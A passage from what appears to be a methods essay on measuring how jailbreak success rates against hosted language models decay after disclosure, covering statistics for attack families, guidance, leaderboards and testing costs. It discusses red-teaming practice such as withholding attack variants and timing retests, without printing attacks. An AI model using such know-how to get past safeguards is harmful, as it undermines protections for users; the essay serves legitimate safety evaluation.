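By day 90, the first batch had lost 70% of its successes, while the unused variants had lost only 30%. The developer had therefore blocked the prompts it received much more thoroughly than the techniques behind them. Some of the 30% loss may come from a general improvement, which the control attack helps to estimate.

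The tester should report the halving time as a range. A classifier update can take effect overnight, so drawing a straight line between the day 7 and day 30 results would give a false impression of precision. If the success rate hasn't halved by day 180, the tester reports "more than 180 days". An attack that starts with a 5% success rate can easily fall below 2.5% by chance, so a second test should confirm the drop.

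Outsiders can estimate the halving time themselves, but it is not quite the same as the repair times that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published. A developer might halve an attack's success rate in a week but need three months to block it completely.

All five figures need intervals that allow for attack families. A patch that blocks one variant of a role-play attack will probably block many of the others, so the 400 prompts in a batch contain much less information than 400 unrelated attacks.

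If each family has m prompts and the results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the ASR grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 6.7, so the 400 prompts give about as much information as 60 independent ones. The 95% interval around the January score of 40% is then about ±12 points instead of ±5. The 35-point fall in the first row is still clear, with an interval of ±14 points even if we treat the two tests as independent. But the 3-point fall along the diagonal has an interval of ±17 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a 20-point improvement to a 14-point deterioration. Adding families would narrow this interval much faster than adding variants of the existing ones.

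To get such intervals from real data, a tester can repeatedly draw whole families at random, with replacement, and recalculate the figure each time. The spread of the results estimates how much the figure would vary if the tester had found a different set of families. The intervals are too narrow when a cohort has only a few families, so a tester with five should report each family's result separately.

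Results can also be related because they share a harmful request. A generalized linear mixed model can account for both relationships by estimating a separate effect for each attack family and each request. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards institute, tested this method on 22 hosted language models and three popular benchmarks, and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing approaches without regression. Those tests did not involve jailbreaks, but jailbreak results have the same structure.

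### What current guidance requires

Official guidance already covers some of these steps, mostly as voluntary advice. The International Network's guide, published in July 2026, covers consistent scoring, checking the judge against human labels, recording versions and settings, and reporting uncertainty. But it deals mainly with tests of what models can do and explicitly excludes attempts to break their safeguards. Jailbreak testers can use its advice on record-keeping, but it doesn't cover when to disclose an attack or how to retest it.

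A US draft, AI 800-2, has a similar focus. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as containing preliminary, voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and expects to publish guidelines for other types of evaluation later. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* presents separate principles for testing safeguards against misuse.

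The closest thing to a requirement is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The International Network notes that one of the code's appendices requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results are valid both inside and outside the test. That condition would be hard to meet with an undated ASR from a changing service, although the code doesn't specify how evaluators should meet it. Disclosure may also get more attention, since MLCommons has contributed to a joint expert submission on it to the international standards group working on ISO/IEC 42119-8.

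### Shorter versions

Few research teams can run retests for six months. For an attack paper, a team can make do with one dated test of each hosted model before disclosure, the same prompts on a frozen open-weight model, and one retest shortly before publication. The team should save all responses so that others can score them with a different judge, and keep one unused batch of variants for anyone who wants to check a later patch.

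*Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) shows why the dates matter. According to its limitations section, updates to the target models may make its attacks less effective. The main target was GPT-OSS-20B, which anyone can download, so others can still check that result. Additional tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hosted model. A reader who gets a lower score on it would need the original test date to judge whether an update could be responsible. The automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4, is also a hosted model, so saved responses would help there too.

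Researchers who propose a defence should test it mainly on a downloaded model, which nobody else can change. If they also test a hosted model, they should send each prompt with and without the defence at almost the same time. They need attacks that the defence was not trained on, at least one attacker who knows how the defence works, and harmless prompts. Long-term retests matter less here because the researchers are comparing two set-ups on the same day.

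A public leaderboard needs the full table of attack cohorts, with a test date in every cell. If FAR.AI tested only newly released models with its July attacks, those models would have an unfair advantage, because their developers have had time to study the full report on those attacks. Each update should therefore test every model still in service against a new cohort of attacks and show the results on old cohorts separately.

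The leaderboard should also list any differences in settings between models. FAR.AI allowed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol up to 128,000 output tokens but Gemini 3.1 Pro only 8,192. It estimates that the lower limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of responses, so the difference hardly matters here, but it could change the ranking on a test with longer answers.

### The costs of measuring

Testing before disclosure leaves users exposed for longer. If a developer needs 10 days to block an attack after hearing about it, a three-day test before disclosure would extend the exposure to 13 days, and a 30-day test would extend it to 40. The tester should therefore set a limit of a few days in the plan and do the slow work first, since writing variants, checking the judge and running the reference model do not require the hosted model.

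Even three days may be too long to wait before reporting a jailbreak that gives reliable help with a biological weapon. The tester should report it immediately and accept a poorer measurement, because closing the gap sooner matters more than getting one clean score. The tester can calculate a rough starting score from the responses that led to the discovery, but it will probably be too high if the tester kept only the prompts that worked.

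Holding back variants is harder to justify, because the tester knows of prompts that may still work after the patch. A developer could reasonably object that those prompts would help it build a better filter. This objection is much weaker if the tester explains the technique in full and withholds only particular wordings, since the developer can generate its own variants with a method such as Rapid Response. The tester can also hand over each batch after using it. If a held-back batch shows that a severe attack still works, the tester should tell the developer that day, even if this spoils later retests.

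Each retest uses up a batch of variants, so the supply runs out quickly. The developer also learns more about the attack family from each retest, so the variants in the last batch will be less surprising than those in the second. A low score on day 180 may therefore be partly a result of the testing. One remedy is to retest some families only on day 180 and compare their scores with those of the families retested throughout.

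If developers learn that tests run every January, April, July and October, they could tighten their filters in those months and relax them afterwards. The tester can choose random dates within each quarter and use ordinary accounts, but the developer may still recognise the prompts. Abraham and Bucknall raise a similar problem with proposals to monitor changes using a standard set of prompts. They think changing the set regularly or keeping some prompts private would reduce the problem but not remove it.

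Before testing a hosted model, the tester can publish the method and approximate period but keep the exact dates and prompts private, because 14 days' notice would give many developers time to update a classifier. MLCommons gave developers that much notice, which was harmless because it tested open-weight models that nobody could patch remotely.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that the legal protections for security researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks. A developer could suspend the tester's account halfway through a series, which would leave a gap in the table. If the tester reports an attack through a bounty programme, a non-disclosure agreement may forbid them from publishing any of the five figures.

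With 400 prompts per batch and ten attempts each, the first test takes up to 4,000 calls per model. Each of the four retests takes up to 8,000, because it includes both the first batch and an unused one. One cohort on four models therefore needs up to 144,000 calls, not counting the controls and harmless prompts. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts for its first leaderboard, so this volume is realistic for an organisation, though not for most individuals. A smaller team could drop the retests on days 7 and 180, which would halve the number of retest calls but make the estimated halving time much less precise.
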